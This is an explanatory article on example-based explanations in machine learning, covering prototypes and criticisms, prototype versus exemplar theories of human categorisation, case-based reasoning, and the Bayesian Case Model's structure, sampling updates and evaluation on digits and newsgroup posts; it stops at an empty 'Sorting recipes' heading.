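# Prototypes and criticisms as explanations of data: case-based reasoning and the Bayesian Case Model

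## What does it mean to explain data with examples?

An example-based explanation consists of one or more data points. A person looks at a few real items from the data instead of a formula, a chart or a rule. Suppose an archive receives a hard disk holding a million photographs with no captions, and an archivist wants to know what is on it. Viewing them all at three seconds each would take more than a hundred eight-hour days. The archivist could quickly get summary statistics such as file sizes and average brightness, but would learn almost nothing from them about what the photographs show. Twenty well-chosen photographs might be enough to show that the disk contains street scenes, family portraits and some unexpected X-rays.

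Choosing the examples well is the hard part. If one photograph in a thousand is an X-ray, a random sample of twenty will contain no X-rays about 98% of the time. To choose better than chance, a program needs a definition of what makes one photograph represent many others well.

### Points, distances and centres

Each photograph is a data point, one item in a dataset. A program compares data points by their features, which are measured properties expressed as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the values a neural network computes from an image in order to recognise it. A class is a group of data points that someone has given the same label, such as "portrait". A cluster is a group that an algorithm finds without labels, because its members lie close together. The archivist's disk has no captions, so at the start it has clusters but no classes.

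Measuring how close two points are requires a distance, a number that is zero when the points are identical and grows as they differ more. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. A kernel instead measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2}$, equals 1 when $x$ and $y$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$.

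Nearest-neighbour classification labels a new point by finding the $k$ labelled points closest to it and assigning the class that most of them belong to. Those neighbours also explain the label, since anyone can look at them.

The simplest way to pick central members of a dataset is k-medoids. The user fixes a number $k$, and the algorithm looks for the set $M$ of $k$ data points that makes the total distance from every point to its nearest member of $M$ as small as possible:

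$$\min_{M,\ |M|=k} \ \sum_i \ \min_{m \in M} d(x_i, m)$$

Suppose five photographs have brightness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. Their average brightness is 6, which none of them has. With $k=1$ the medoid is the photograph at 3, because its distances to the others have the smallest total, 21 (the photographs at 2 and 4 each come to 22). A medoid is a real photograph that a person can look at, whereas the average of a thousand photographs is a grey blur. But nothing about the photograph at 3 would lead the archivist to expect the one at 20. This is the reason for adding criticisms, which are data points from the regions that the chosen representatives, or prototypes, represent badly.

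### What an example can explain

The archivist's twenty photographs explain a dataset. A single photograph from the middle of a cluster explains a group by showing roughly what its members have in common. Suppose the archive then installs a classifier, and it labels a holiday snapshot as an X-ray. An example that shows the archivist why has to explain one decision of one model.

Explaining data and explaining a decision are separate jobs, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. The medoids of the raw photographs stay the same whichever classifier the archive installs, and they would be the same if it installed none. So they can't, by themselves, reveal anything about how the classifier decides. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that draw their examples from the training data, make a similar point about similar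 cases. A distance over raw inputs amounts to an analysis of the data. The model comes into it only if the distance uses something from the model, such as the activity in a network's last hidden layer. (There is an in-between use as well: run the classifier on the prototypes and criticisms of the data, and see which ones it gets wrong.)

Researchers have put several quite different things on the screen under the heading of examples:

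| Kind of example | Rule for choosing it | Question it addresses | Does the rule need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Represents a dataset, class or cluster | What is typical here? | Usually not |
| Criticism | Lies where the prototypes represent the data badly | What do the prototypes leave out? | Usually not |
| Similar case | Closest training point to the input in question | What else is like this? | Only if the distance uses one |
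| Counterfactual | Closest point that gets a different prediction | What would have to differ to change the answer? | Yes |
| Influential training point | Would change the model most if it were missing from the training data | Which data made the model behave this way? | Yes |

A viewer who doesn't know the rule for choosing an example can't tell which of the five kinds it is. A photograph of a husky could be any of them, and its meaning would differ each time. As a counterfactual for a picture of a wolf, it shows roughly how far the picture is from the model's boundary between the two animals. As an influential training point, it may be an unusual image that looks nothing like the wolf. Poché and colleagues note that this is because the standard measure of influence gives extra weight to points on which the model has a high training error. Finding influential points exactly would require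 retraining the model once for each point left out, so in practice researchers approximate.

"Typical" has two meanings in this literature. For Poché and colleagues, a prototype represents the data. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people with no technical training, defines a typical example as the instance to which the model assigns the highest probability of a given prediction. Its illustration is a patient with the characteristic signs of diabetes, and in that case the two definitions would probably pick similar people. They can pick different examples if, say, a classifier has learned to recognise X-rays by a hospital's stamp in the corner. The image it classifies with the most confidence may be the one with the largest stamp, and that image could be very unrepresentative of the X-rays in the dataset.

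### How people sort things into categories

The case for examples draws heavily on psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her collaborators argued that most everyday categories are graded, against the older view that a category is defined by features that all its members and nothing else have. People can readily rank members of a category by how good an example they are. Among furniture, for example, chairs and tables come near the top and pictures and vases near the bottom. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had people list the attributes of various items and found that more typical items shared more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with other categories. Category boundaries are also unclear. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* summarises James Hampton's finding that people only just accept a sink as a kitchen utensil and only just reject a sponge, with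 plenty of disagreement and no obvious break between members and non-members.

Prototype theory turns this into a claim about memory. As people meet members of a category they form an impression of its central tendency, the prototype, and they then assign a new item to the category whose prototype it resembles most. (The psychologists' prototype can be an average that nobody has ever seen. In machine learning it is usually a real data point, or a part of one.)

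The rival account does without the average. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people store the individual examples, or exemplars, and judge a new item by its similarity to all of them. Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, writes similarity as a function of distance. For two categories, and leaving out a weight for how often each example came up in training, the probability of putting item $x$ in category A is

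$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a)}{\sum_{a \in A} s(x,a) + \sum_{b \in B} s(x,b)}, \qquad s(x,y) = e^{-d(x,y)}$$

The formula adds up the similarity of $x$ to every stored member of A and divides by its total similarity to everything in memory. In Medin and Schaffer's version, each feature has two values, and the similarity of two items is a product with one factor between 0 and 1 for each feature on which they differ. This is equivalent to the exponential form when distances add up across features, since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the factors multiply, one large difference can bring similarity close to zero however many other features match. Medin and Schaffer use this to explain why nobody mistakes a mannequin for a human being.

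A small set of cards from their paper includes one that the two accounts classify differently. Each card has four features, say colour, form, size and position, and each feature is 1 or 0. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001. Category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. On every feature the most common value is 1 in A and 0 in B, so the prototypes are 1111 and 0000. The card 0001 differs from A's prototype on three features and from B's on only one, so the prototype account puts it in B, though it belongs to A. For the exemplar sum, suppose each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. The card's similarity to the members of A is then 0.027 + 0.008 + 1 = 1.035 (the 1 is the card matching itself), and its similarity to the members of B is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.627. The formula therefore puts it in A 62% of the time.

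The two accounts also predict different answers for unfamiliar cards. This matters because the difference on a familiar card could come entirely from its match with itself, and a prototype theorist can also allow people to memorise the odd exception. The new card 0101 is two features away from each prototype, so the prototype account gives A and B equal chances. The exemplar formula classifies it as an A 61% of the time, because it has one near neighbour in A and none that near in B.

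Medin and Schaffer then tested people on a larger set, with 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111 in category A and 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000 in B. A's prototype is again 1111, so 1110 is more typical than 1010 and ought to be easier to learn. But 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and from no member of B, while 1110 is one feature away from one other member of A and two members of B. With the same factor of 0.3, the exemplar formula gives a predicted accuracy of 85% for 1010 and 71% for 1110. Thirty-two volunteers sorted the cards with feedback for up to 16 rounds. They found the less typical card easier, averaging 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110.

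People classify prototypes well even when they have never seen them, and a model that stores only exemplars can explain why. Nosofsky modeled an earlier experiment in which people learned to assign descriptions of persons to two clubs. Afterwards they classified the two prototypical descriptions most confidently, though neither had appeared in training, but they were surer of having seen certain other descriptions that had appeared often. Other researchers had read this as a sign that people store both instances and an abstraction. Nosofsky reproduced both patterns from stored instances alone, with one free parameter and rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.94 with the ratings. In his model, classification depends on similarity to one club relative to the other, which is highest for the prototypes. Recognition depends instead on similarity to everything in memory, so the often-repeated descriptions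 score highest. Good performance on typical items is therefore weak evidence that people store prototypes.

Later results have not settled the question in favor of exemplars. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, added a fifth card to category B, which makes B's prototype unambiguous, and had 44 students learn the categories as drawings of robots. They conclude that prototypes describe the learning best, but their data look more mixed. Over the whole experiment, an exemplar model fitted 26 of the 44 students better, and the advantage of 1110 over 1010 appeared only in the second half, by a margin right at the threshold of significance. The firmer finding is that the prototype model fitted more students as learning went on. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*,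 a prototype model fitted 41 of 71 participants best and an exemplar model 14, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

All of these are laboratory categories with a few features. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected over 500,000 judgments of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, and took their features from neural networks trained to recognise images. For these photographs, simple prototype models predicted people's choices about as well as exemplar models did. Which account fits seems to depend on the categories, how far learning has progressed, and the features the researcher uses.

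### Reasoning from cases

The closest counterpart to the exemplar account in artificial intelligence is case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and adapting their solutions. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it as a cycle of four steps, which Poché and colleagues list as retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose a boiler keeps cutting out on cold nights. The system retrieves the most similar fault on file, a boiler that cut out because its drain pipe had frozen. It reuses the old remedy and suggests thawing the pipe. But this pipe runs indoors and can't have frozen, so the engineer revises the remedy, looks for another blockage and finds a plug of dirt. The system then retains the new fault and its remedy as another case.

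The retrieved case also serves as an explanation, because the system suggested the pipe on the basis of that other boiler. Methods that explain a separate model by similar cases generally borrow only the retrieve step, often as a plain nearest-neighbour search, and leave the person who looks at the case to adapt it. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) also point out in *The Bayesian Case Model* that case-based reasoning needs past problems with solutions and doesn't discover the structure of a dataset without labels. The archivist has no solved cases, and Kim and colleagues built the Bayesian Case Model to find clusters and their prototypes in that situation.

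Part of the motivation for explaining data with examples comes from research on how experts make decisions. Gary Klein and others studied experienced fire commanders on the job and found that a commander matches the situation to a typical case, in which certain actions are appropriate and usually work. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The argument is that if skilled people already think this way under pressure, software that shows them good cases gives them information in a form they can use.

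How people reason doesn't settle which explanations help them, though the argument is attractive. A fire commander compares a burning building with remembered cases, using a sense of similarity developed over years of fires. A person looking at an example on a screen has someone else's case, selected using someone else's distance measure. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where the viewer may assume that colour made them similar when the model used shape. The psychological theories also have different implications for which examples to show. If people store averages, a few central examples might be enough, but if they store individual cases, they might do better with a wide spread that includes the awkward ones near a boundary. The volunteers in those experiments also had many rounds of practice with feedback, unlike someone who glances at three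 photographs.

People's reactions to examples are also weak evidence that the examples helped them understand. In user studies that Poché and colleagues cite, people generally found similar cases more convincing than other kinds of explanation, but a convincing example can accompany a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues report a study of 1,150 people by Carrie Cai and colleagues, in which people who saw similar examples felt they understood an AI system better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always have this effect, partly because they exposed the system's limits. To find out whether examples really improve understanding, an experimenter has to give people a task with a right answer, show some of them examples and others something else, and count how many in each group get it right.

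## How does the Bayesian Case Model find prototypes and the features that matter?

Kim and colleagues presented the Bayesian Case Model (BCM) in 2014 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. BCM sorts unlabelled data into clusters and describes each one by a prototype, which is a real item from the dataset, and a subspace, which is the set of features that define the cluster. For instance, it represents a cluster of chili recipes by one of those recipes, with three of its ingredients marked. With k-medoids, the user must choose one distance measure beforehand for all clusters, whereas BCM learns from the data which features to compare, and these can differ between clusters. This is useful because a good example needn't resemble the new case in every way. Someone who likes the same horror films as you is a good guide to horror films, even if you disagree about cartoons.

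### Mixtures and topics

A mixture model assumes that the data came from a few hidden sources, each with its own probability of producing each feature. Suppose a drawer holds unsigned recipes by two cooks. Cinnamon tends to appear with butter, and lime with chili powder, so a reader could sort most of the recipes without knowing anything about the cooks. A mixture model gives each cook a set of probabilities (one uses cinnamon in 60% of recipes, the other in 5%), and an algorithm looks for the probabilities and the division of the recipes that together fit the pile best. The recipes from one source form a cluster.

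In the simplest version, each item comes from a single source. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) describes a model, LDA, that lets one item draw on several. It treats each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of probabilities with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. To produce an article about the cost of a new stadium, the model would choose a topic for each word, say sport with probability 0.6 and politics with probability 0.4, and then choose the word from that topic's list. This procedure is useful, though unrealistic, because an algorithm can work backwards from a collection of articles to estimate the topics. A person then reads the lists and gives the topics names such as "sport" and "politics".

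The lists are hard to interpret. Software usually prints only the most probable few of a vocabulary's thousands of words, and even those words' probabilities are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues ran LDA on a set of cartoon smiley faces with four features each: eyes, mouth, shape and colour. For one cluster, the three most probable feature values had probabilities of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.12. LDA treats each face as a document of four words, so a value that every face shared would make up only about a quarter of the cluster's words. The 0.26 therefore suggests that nearly all the faces in the cluster had the first value, though a reader might think that only about a quarter did.

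The lists also leave out which values occurred together. The top five ingredients of a topic may never have met in one dish. A real recipe can't have this problem, and it needs no arithmetic to read. (In the recipe experiment that Kim and colleagues ran, people did sort dishes more accurately with prototypes than with LDA's top ingredients.)

### A model that copies from prototypes

BCM keeps the mixture and changes the description of each cluster. It starts with $N$ observations, each with $P$ features, and every feature takes one of a fixed set of values. The user chooses the number of clusters, $S$. The model then has six kinds of variable, and only the last of them is visible in the data:

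| Variable | Meaning | How the model generates it |
|---|---|---|
| $p_s$ | Prototype of cluster $s$ | $\text{Uniform}(1, N)$: any observation, with equal chances |
| $\omega_{sj}$ | 1 if feature $j$ matters in cluster $s$, otherwise 0 | $\text{Bernoulli}(q)$: 1 with probability $q$ |
| $\phi_{sj}$ | Probabilities of feature $j$'s possible values in cluster $s$ | $\text{Dirichlet}(g_{sj})$ |
| $\pi_i$ | Mixture weights: how much observation $i$ draws on each cluster | $\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$ |
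| $z_{ij}$ | The cluster that supplies feature $j$ of observation $i$ | $\text{Multinomial}(\pi_i)$: one draw using those weights |
| $x_{ij}$ | The value of feature $j$ in observation $i$ | $\text{Multinomial}(\phi_{z_{ij}j})$: one draw from that cluster's probabilities |

The features with $\omega_{sj} = 1$ make up the subspace of cluster $s$. The user sets the hyperparameters $q$, $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $c$ in advance; $\lambda$ and $c$ appear inside $g$.

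A Dirichlet distribution produces lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters act like counts of imaginary earlier observations, so with parameters 8, 1 and 1, the lists average 80%, 10% and 10%. Larger parameters in the same proportions keep the lists closer to that average.

To generate a smiley face, the model first draws its mixture weights, say 90% for cluster 1, 8% for cluster 2 and 2% for cluster 3. It then picks a cluster for the colour using those weights, and picks a colour using that cluster's colour probabilities. It does the same for the shape, the eyes and the mouth. One face can therefore take its colour from one cluster and its mouth from another. (Read literally, the process is circular, since the prototypes are among the observations it is supposed to generate. This does no harm when the data already exist and the model's job is to score possible explanations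 of them.)

Prototypes influence the data through the function $g$, which sets the parameters for $\phi$:

$$g_{sj}(v) = \lambda\left(1 + c \cdot \mathbb{1}[\omega_{sj}=1 \text{ and } p_{sj}=v]\right)$$

The bracketed indicator equals 1 when feature $j$ matters in the cluster and $v$ is the prototype's value for it, and 0 otherwise. Take the settings that Kim and colleagues used for the smiley faces, $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$, and suppose there are three colours: green, orange and blue. If colour matters and the prototype is green, then $g$ is 51 for green and 1 for each of the others. Before any data come in, the average probability of green is 51/53, or 96%. If colour doesn't matter, $g$ is 1 for all three and each colour averages 1/3. (The paper's prose gives the boosted value as $\lambda + c$, which matches the formula only when $\lambda$ is 1.)

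The model assumes that the prototype doesn't help predict the values of an unimportant feature, but those values needn't be evenly spread. Kim and colleagues describe their distribution as looking uniform, which is true only on average. With parameters 1, 1 and 1, the Dirichlet distribution treats every possible mix of the three colours as equally likely, including one with 70% green. Raising $\lambda$ would push the mix towards equal thirds and also make the copying of important features stricter.

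The hyperparameter $\alpha$ controls how much each observation mixes clusters. With three clusters and every entry of $\alpha$ equal to 1, all four features of a face come from the same cluster 20% of the time. With entries of 0.1, the setting for the smiley faces, the figure is 73%.

Kim and colleagues say that LDA could easily produce a face whose eyes and nose couldn't physically go together, because it assumes the feature values in a topic are independent. They say BCM would be unlikely to do this. Like LDA, BCM draws each feature separately once it has the clusters' probabilities, but the favoured values for a cluster's important features all come from one real observation, so they have occurred together at least once. BCM also needs a small $\alpha$ to avoid such faces, because otherwise a face could take its eyes from one prototype and its nose from another.

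A conference reviewer called the model a variation of LDA. Kim and colleagues replied that it represents information in a fundamentally different way, and that the only substantive similarity was the mixture both start from. The reviewer has a point about the mathematics, because with every $\omega$ set to 0 the model is close to ordinary LDA with a separate vocabulary for each feature. But the objection is also fair, because that version loses the prototypes and important features, which are what a person would read.

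### Finding the hidden variables

The model describes how clusters produce data, so the user has to infer the clusters from the data. There are too many possibilities to try them all. Kim and colleagues' smiley dataset has 240 faces, which makes 960 feature values, and each could come from any of three clusters. That gives about $10^{458}$ combinations, without counting the possible prototypes or subspaces.

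Gibbs sampling explores the combinations by changing one variable at a time. It begins by giving every hidden variable a value, often at random. It then takes one variable, calculates the probability of each value it could have if all the others were correct, and draws a new value with those probabilities. It does the same for each of the other variables, then starts again. Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations in their main tests. In the long run, the sampler visits each combination in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. Because it draws values at random instead of always taking the most probable one, the sampler can leave a poor combination.

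Collapsed Gibbs sampling uses an exact formula to average over all possible values of $\phi$ and $\pi$, so the sampler only has to draw $z$, $\omega$ and $p$. We can then estimate $\phi$ by counting the values in each cluster. The technique is common for LDA, and *PRISM-GEP*, a 2026 paper on gene expression in single cells, describes it as a widely adopted baseline.

The first published update reassigns one feature value to a cluster. In slightly simplified notation, it is

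$$P(z_{ij}=s \mid \text{everything else}) \ \propto\ \frac{\alpha/S + n_{is}}{\alpha + n_i} \times \frac{g_{sj}(x_{ij}) + m_{sj}(x_{ij})}{\sum_v \left(g_{sj}(v) + m_{sj}(v)\right)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of other features that observation $i$ has, and $n_{is}$ is how many of them are currently in cluster $s$. $m_{sj}(v)$ is the number of other observations whose feature $j$ has value $v$ and is currently in cluster $s$. In this formula $\alpha$ is the sum of the $S$ entries. The first fraction is larger for clusters that contain more of the observation's other features, and the second is larger for clusters where this value is common or where the prototype has it.

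Suppose the sampler has reached the colour of a green face. Two of the face's other features are in cluster 1, one is in cluster 2 and none is in cluster 3. With entries of 0.1, the first fraction is 2.1/3.3 for cluster 1, 1.1/3.3 for cluster 2 and 0.1/3.3 for cluster 3. Each cluster already has ten colours from other faces:

- In cluster 1 colour matters, the prototype is green, and nine of the ten colours are green. The second fraction is (51 + 9)/(53 + 10), or 0.95.
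- In cluster 2 colour matters, the prototype is orange, and all ten colours are orange. The fraction is (1 + 0)/(53 + 10), or 0.02.
- In cluster 3 colour doesn't matter, and four of the ten colours are green. The fraction is (1 + 4)/(3 + 10), or 0.38.

Multiplying the two fractions and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives cluster 1 a probability of 97%, cluster 2 just under 1% and cluster 3 about 2%.

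The second update decides whether a feature matters in a cluster. Kim and colleagues give a score for each answer, and dividing one by the other gives the odds that it does:

$$\frac{P(\omega_{sj}=1)}{P(\omega_{sj}=0)} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{B(g^{(1)}+m)\,/\,B(g^{(1)})}{B(g^{(0)}+m)\,/\,B(g^{(0)})}, \qquad B(a) = \frac{\prod_v \Gamma(a_v)}{\Gamma\left(\sum_v a_v\right)}$$

In this formula $m$ is the list of counts for the feature's values in the cluster, and $g^{(1)}$ and $g^{(0)}$ are the lists that $g$ produces when the feature matters and when it doesn't. The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials, with $\Gamma(n) = (n-1)!$ for whole numbers. (Anyone implementing the model from the paper should watch for two misprints. The sum in the first update runs over clusters where it should run over values, and the second update lacks brackets around $1-q$.)

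The ratio of $B$ functions is the probability of seeing the cluster's values one after another, which is easier to calculate. The ten colours in cluster 1 are nine green, like the prototype, one orange and no blue. If colour matters, the imaginary counts start at 51 for green, 1 for orange and 1 for blue. The first green has probability 51/53. It adds one to the green count, so the second has probability 52/54, and so on to 59/61 for the ninth. The orange then has probability 1/62. The product is 0.0117. If colour doesn't matter, all three counts start at 1, and the same steps give 1/3 × 2/4 × … × 9/11 × 1/12, which is 1/660 or 0.0015. With $q = 0.5$, the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, so the odds that colour matters are 0.0117/0.0015, or about 7.7 to 1. The sampler therefore sets $\omega$ to 1 with a probability of 89%.

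The ten colours in cluster 3 split 4, 3 and 3. Suppose the prototype there is green as well, and that the four are green. The odds that colour matters are then about 0.0002 to 1, so the sampler would turn the feature on about once in 5,000 draws. The same calculation for some other splits shows how much agreement the model requires at these settings:

| Ten colours (prototype's colour first) | Probability if colour matters | Probability if it doesn't | Odds that it matters |
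|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.015 | 46 to 1 |
| 9, 1, 0 | 0.012 | 0.0015 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.00040 | 0.00034 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 7, 3, 0 | 0.000020 | 0.00013 | 0.16 to 1 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000036 | 0.0002 to 1 |
| 1, 9, 0 | 0.00000000005 | 0.0015 | 0.00000003 to 1 |

The last row has as much agreement as the second, but on a colour the prototype doesn't have, so the model treats colour as unimportant. A badly chosen prototype can hide a real pattern, which is why the sampler has to revise the prototypes too.

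Kim and colleagues sample the prototypes but print no formula for doing so. One follows from the model. Every observation starts with the same chance of being the prototype, so its probability is proportional to the product, over the important features, of the same kind of sequence probability:

$$P(p_s = x_k \mid \text{everything else}) \ \propto \prod_{j:\ \omega_{sj}=1} \frac{B(g_{sj}+m_{sj})}{B(g_{sj})}, \quad \text{with } g_{sj} \text{ computed from } x_k$$

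Medin and Schaffer's category A has five members, 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and its psychological prototype, 1111, isn't among them. Suppose these five cards are the whole dataset, all in one cluster, and that all four features matter, with $\lambda$ and $c$ as before. The cards 1110 and 1011 then tie as the most probable prototype, at about 48% each. Each differs from the majority on only one feature, where the cards split three to two. The card 1010 differs on two such features and gets about 3%. The other two cards each differ on a feature where the split is four to one, and they get almost nothing. Kim and colleagues define the prototype as the observation with the highest probability and choose arbitrarily when there is a tie.

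The product excludes unimportant features, so BCM's prototypes are typical in the features that define the cluster but may be unusual in others. A chili recipe with peaches would be as good a prototype as one without, as long as peaches weren't in the subspace.

The sampler doesn't always settle on one answer. Accuracy on a collection of newsgroup posts jumped up and down between iterations, and Kim and colleagues explained to the reviewers that the posterior can have several peaks and samples can come from any of them. The same data can therefore support more than one set of clusters and prototypes. Kim (2015) used this in a doctoral thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, restarting the sampler from different points to prepare thirty alternative groupings of students' code for an experiment with programming teachers.

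### What the clusters look like

BCM describes the first cluster of smiley faces with one green, square face and a note that colour and shape matter. Colour (orange) and the eyes matter in the second cluster, and the eyes and mouth in the third. LDA ranked the same two features highest in each cluster, so here the two methods differ only in what they show a person. This is an easy example, because Kim and colleagues generated the faces from BCM's assumptions. Recovering the right clusters shows that the inference works when those assumptions hold.

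The recipes are real data from a cooking competition for computer programs. The prototype of BCM's chili cluster is a dish called "Generic chili recipe". Its ingredients are beer, chili powder, cumin, garlic, meat, oil, onion, pepper, salt and tomato, and the cluster's subspace consists of beer, chili powder and tomato. Another cluster's prototype is microwave brownies, with baking powder and chocolate in its subspace.

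The update for $\omega$ depends only on whether the values within a cluster agree with its prototype, and involves no comparison between clusters. A subspace therefore contains the features that a cluster's members have in common, so the marked ingredients don't necessarily set chili apart from other dishes. For example, tomato is in the chili subspace even though the prototype of the pasta cluster also contains it.

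Handwritten digits show the same effect. Each feature is one pixel of a 16-by-16 image. In early iterations, the subspaces mostly pick out pixels near the border, because those are blank in most digits. Later they shift towards the pixels that define each digit, including blank ones. For example, the empty space on the left of a 7, where a 9 would have its loop, helps identify it as a 7. The subspaces can also be large. Kim and colleagues set $q$ to 0.8 for their accuracy tests on the digits, so an average subspace under the prior contains about 205 of the 256 pixels.

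Accounts conflict on how well this worked for 3s and 5s, which share many pixels. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2014) write in *Latent Case Model*, a technical report that describes BCM under its earlier name, that the two digits usually end up in one cluster. According to the conference paper, BCM learns to separate them. Kim's thesis repeats most of the paper's text but changes this sentence to say that BCM learns a cluster of 5s and 3s. The change looks like a correction, so BCM probably did not separate the two digits.

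### Limits and proposed extensions

Every feature has to take one of a fixed set of values. For the digits, Kim and colleagues sorted 256 shades of grey into seven bins numbered 0 to 6. With the basic version of $g$, if the prototype's pixel is in bin 3, a pixel in bin 4 counts as no more similar to it than one in bin 6. Kim and colleagues propose replacing the exact match with a test of closeness, so that $g$ boosts every value whose squared difference from the prototype's is at most some threshold. With a threshold of 1, bins 2, 3 and 4 would each get a prior probability of 32%, whereas the basic version gives bin 3 alone 89%. This change still requires bins, because $\phi$ needs one probability for each possible value. In *Bayesian Patchworks*, a related model for medical cases, Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) use a similar closeness test and suggest then drawing the feature from a normal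 or other continuous distribution, which would remove the need for bins.

The user also has to choose the number of clusters. Kim and colleagues used ten for the digits, where the number was known in advance, but an archivist with a million uncaptioned photographs wouldn't know how many to choose. Kim and colleagues write that a non-parametric mixture model, which infers the number of clusters from the data, would easily relax this assumption. Kim's thesis, a year later, still lists that extension as future work, along with a hierarchy of clusters and sub-clusters.

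Setting the hyperparameters is harder. Kim and colleagues consider 1 a natural value for the entries of $\alpha$, though they used 0.1 and 0.01 in their own examples. For $q$, $\lambda$ and $c$ they suggest cross-validation (trying several values and testing each on held-back data), intuition, or an extra layer in the model that would treat these numbers as unknown too. They found that reasonable choices made little difference to classification accuracy on the digits. But the explanation can change even when accuracy doesn't. For the 7, 3, 0 split in the table, the odds are about 6 to 1 against colour mattering when $c = 50$, and 2.7 to 1 in favour when $c = 5$. A person would probably understand the same cluster differently depending on which output they saw.

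Kim's thesis describes an interactive version that lets someone who knows the data make part of this choice. Each feature in each cluster has its own $q$, which starts at 0.8, and the user can mark a feature as important. If the user is only somewhat confident, the program multiplies that $q$ by a constant greater than 1, up to a maximum of 1. Raising $q$ to 0.9, for instance, changes the starting odds from 4:1 to 9:1, which the data can still outweigh. If the user is very confident, the program sets $\omega$ as instructed and re-clusters the data with that value fixed.

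In BCM, the same features matter for every member of a cluster. Moghaddass and Rudin name this as a central difference from their own model, Bayesian Patchworks, in which the important features can differ for every pair of patients. They object to nearest-neighbour methods that use one fixed distance, because a patient with a heart condition and a sports injury should be compared with some patients on the heart condition and with others on the injury. BCM partly allows this, since it can take different features from different clusters, but within each cluster a single prototype supplies the favoured value for each important feature. In Bayesian Patchworks, any past patient can serve as a comparison, and several can vote on each feature. This makes the model more flexible, but it requires a separate indicator for every combination of new patient, past patient and feature. It also lacks the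 small, fixed set of prototypes that makes BCM useful as a summary of a dataset.

Large datasets would be slow to process. With 700 images of digits, 256 pixels each, and ten clusters, one pass over the assignments alone requires calculating about 1.8 million scores, and a run has 1,000 passes. For the archivist's million photographs at the same size, with ten clusters, one pass would require about 2.6 billion. Kim names some faster approximate methods that might scale better, but notes that one standard method, variational inference, wouldn't give simple update formulas without changes to the model.

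With any of these extensions, a prototype would still have to be a real observation. The best available member may therefore lack a value that most of its cluster shares, as both of the tied cards do. Kim suggests allowing several prototypes per cluster and rewarding the model for making them diverse, so that one could show what another lacks. Each would still have features irrelevant to its cluster, and a viewer who sees the prototypes without their subspaces has to guess which features those are.

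## How well did the Bayesian Case Model predict, and did it help people?

Kim and colleagues tested whether BCM's clusters help to predict labels, and whether people understand a cluster better from its prototype than from a list of LDA's most probable features.

### Digits and newsgroup posts

BCM doesn't predict labels by itself. For an image of a digit it produces ten mixture weights, one for each cluster. Kim and colleagues passed these weights to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples where to put the boundaries between classes. They did the same with LDA's topics. The SVM's accuracy therefore shows how much information about the digit is left after a model has reduced 256 pixels to ten numbers. (One conference reviewer found this puzzling and asked "To what end?" Kim and colleagues replied that it was the standard way to evaluate clusters,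 and offered to describe it in full.)

The samples contained 10 to 70 images of each digit, or 100 to 450 posts from each of four newsgroups. With 70 images per digit, 700 in all, the SVM using BCM's weights was 77% accurate, with a standard deviation of 3 points. LDA reached 76%, but on the full digit dataset. Kim and colleagues report that BCM matched or exceeded LDA's accuracy on samples of equal size, and they credit part of the difference to the way prototypes tie features together. They plot BCM's accuracy on the newsgroups without stating a figure. Their 68% for LDA can't serve as a benchmark for BCM because it comes from the full collection of twenty newsgroups, which are harder to tell apart than four.

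LDA is a sensible control for testing whether tying every cluster to a real observation makes the clusters worse, because both models start from the same kind of mixture and only BCM has this constraint. The constraint apparently didn't make BCM's clusters worse. The comparison doesn't show that BCM is a good classifier, because LDA is a weak one on images. Ordinary classifiers trained on the pixels get well over 90% of handwritten digits right. BCM seems to merge the 3s and 5s, which could by itself lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points, since those two digits make up a fifth of the images and a guess between them is right half the time.

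The SVM also never uses the prototypes. Replacing each one with a random member of its cluster after training would not change the accuracy. So the SVM test provides evidence about the clusters, but very little about whether BCM picks good examples of them.

Kim and colleagues calculated one score that depends on the prototypes. They gave each observation the label of its cluster's prototype and counted how often that label was right. Kim puts the result at about 70% for the digits, without an SVM. However, both samplers started with half of the labels incorrect, and so half correct. Someone with unlabelled data couldn't start there and might do worse, because a Gibbs sampler can stay near its starting point for a long time.

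### Sorting recipes

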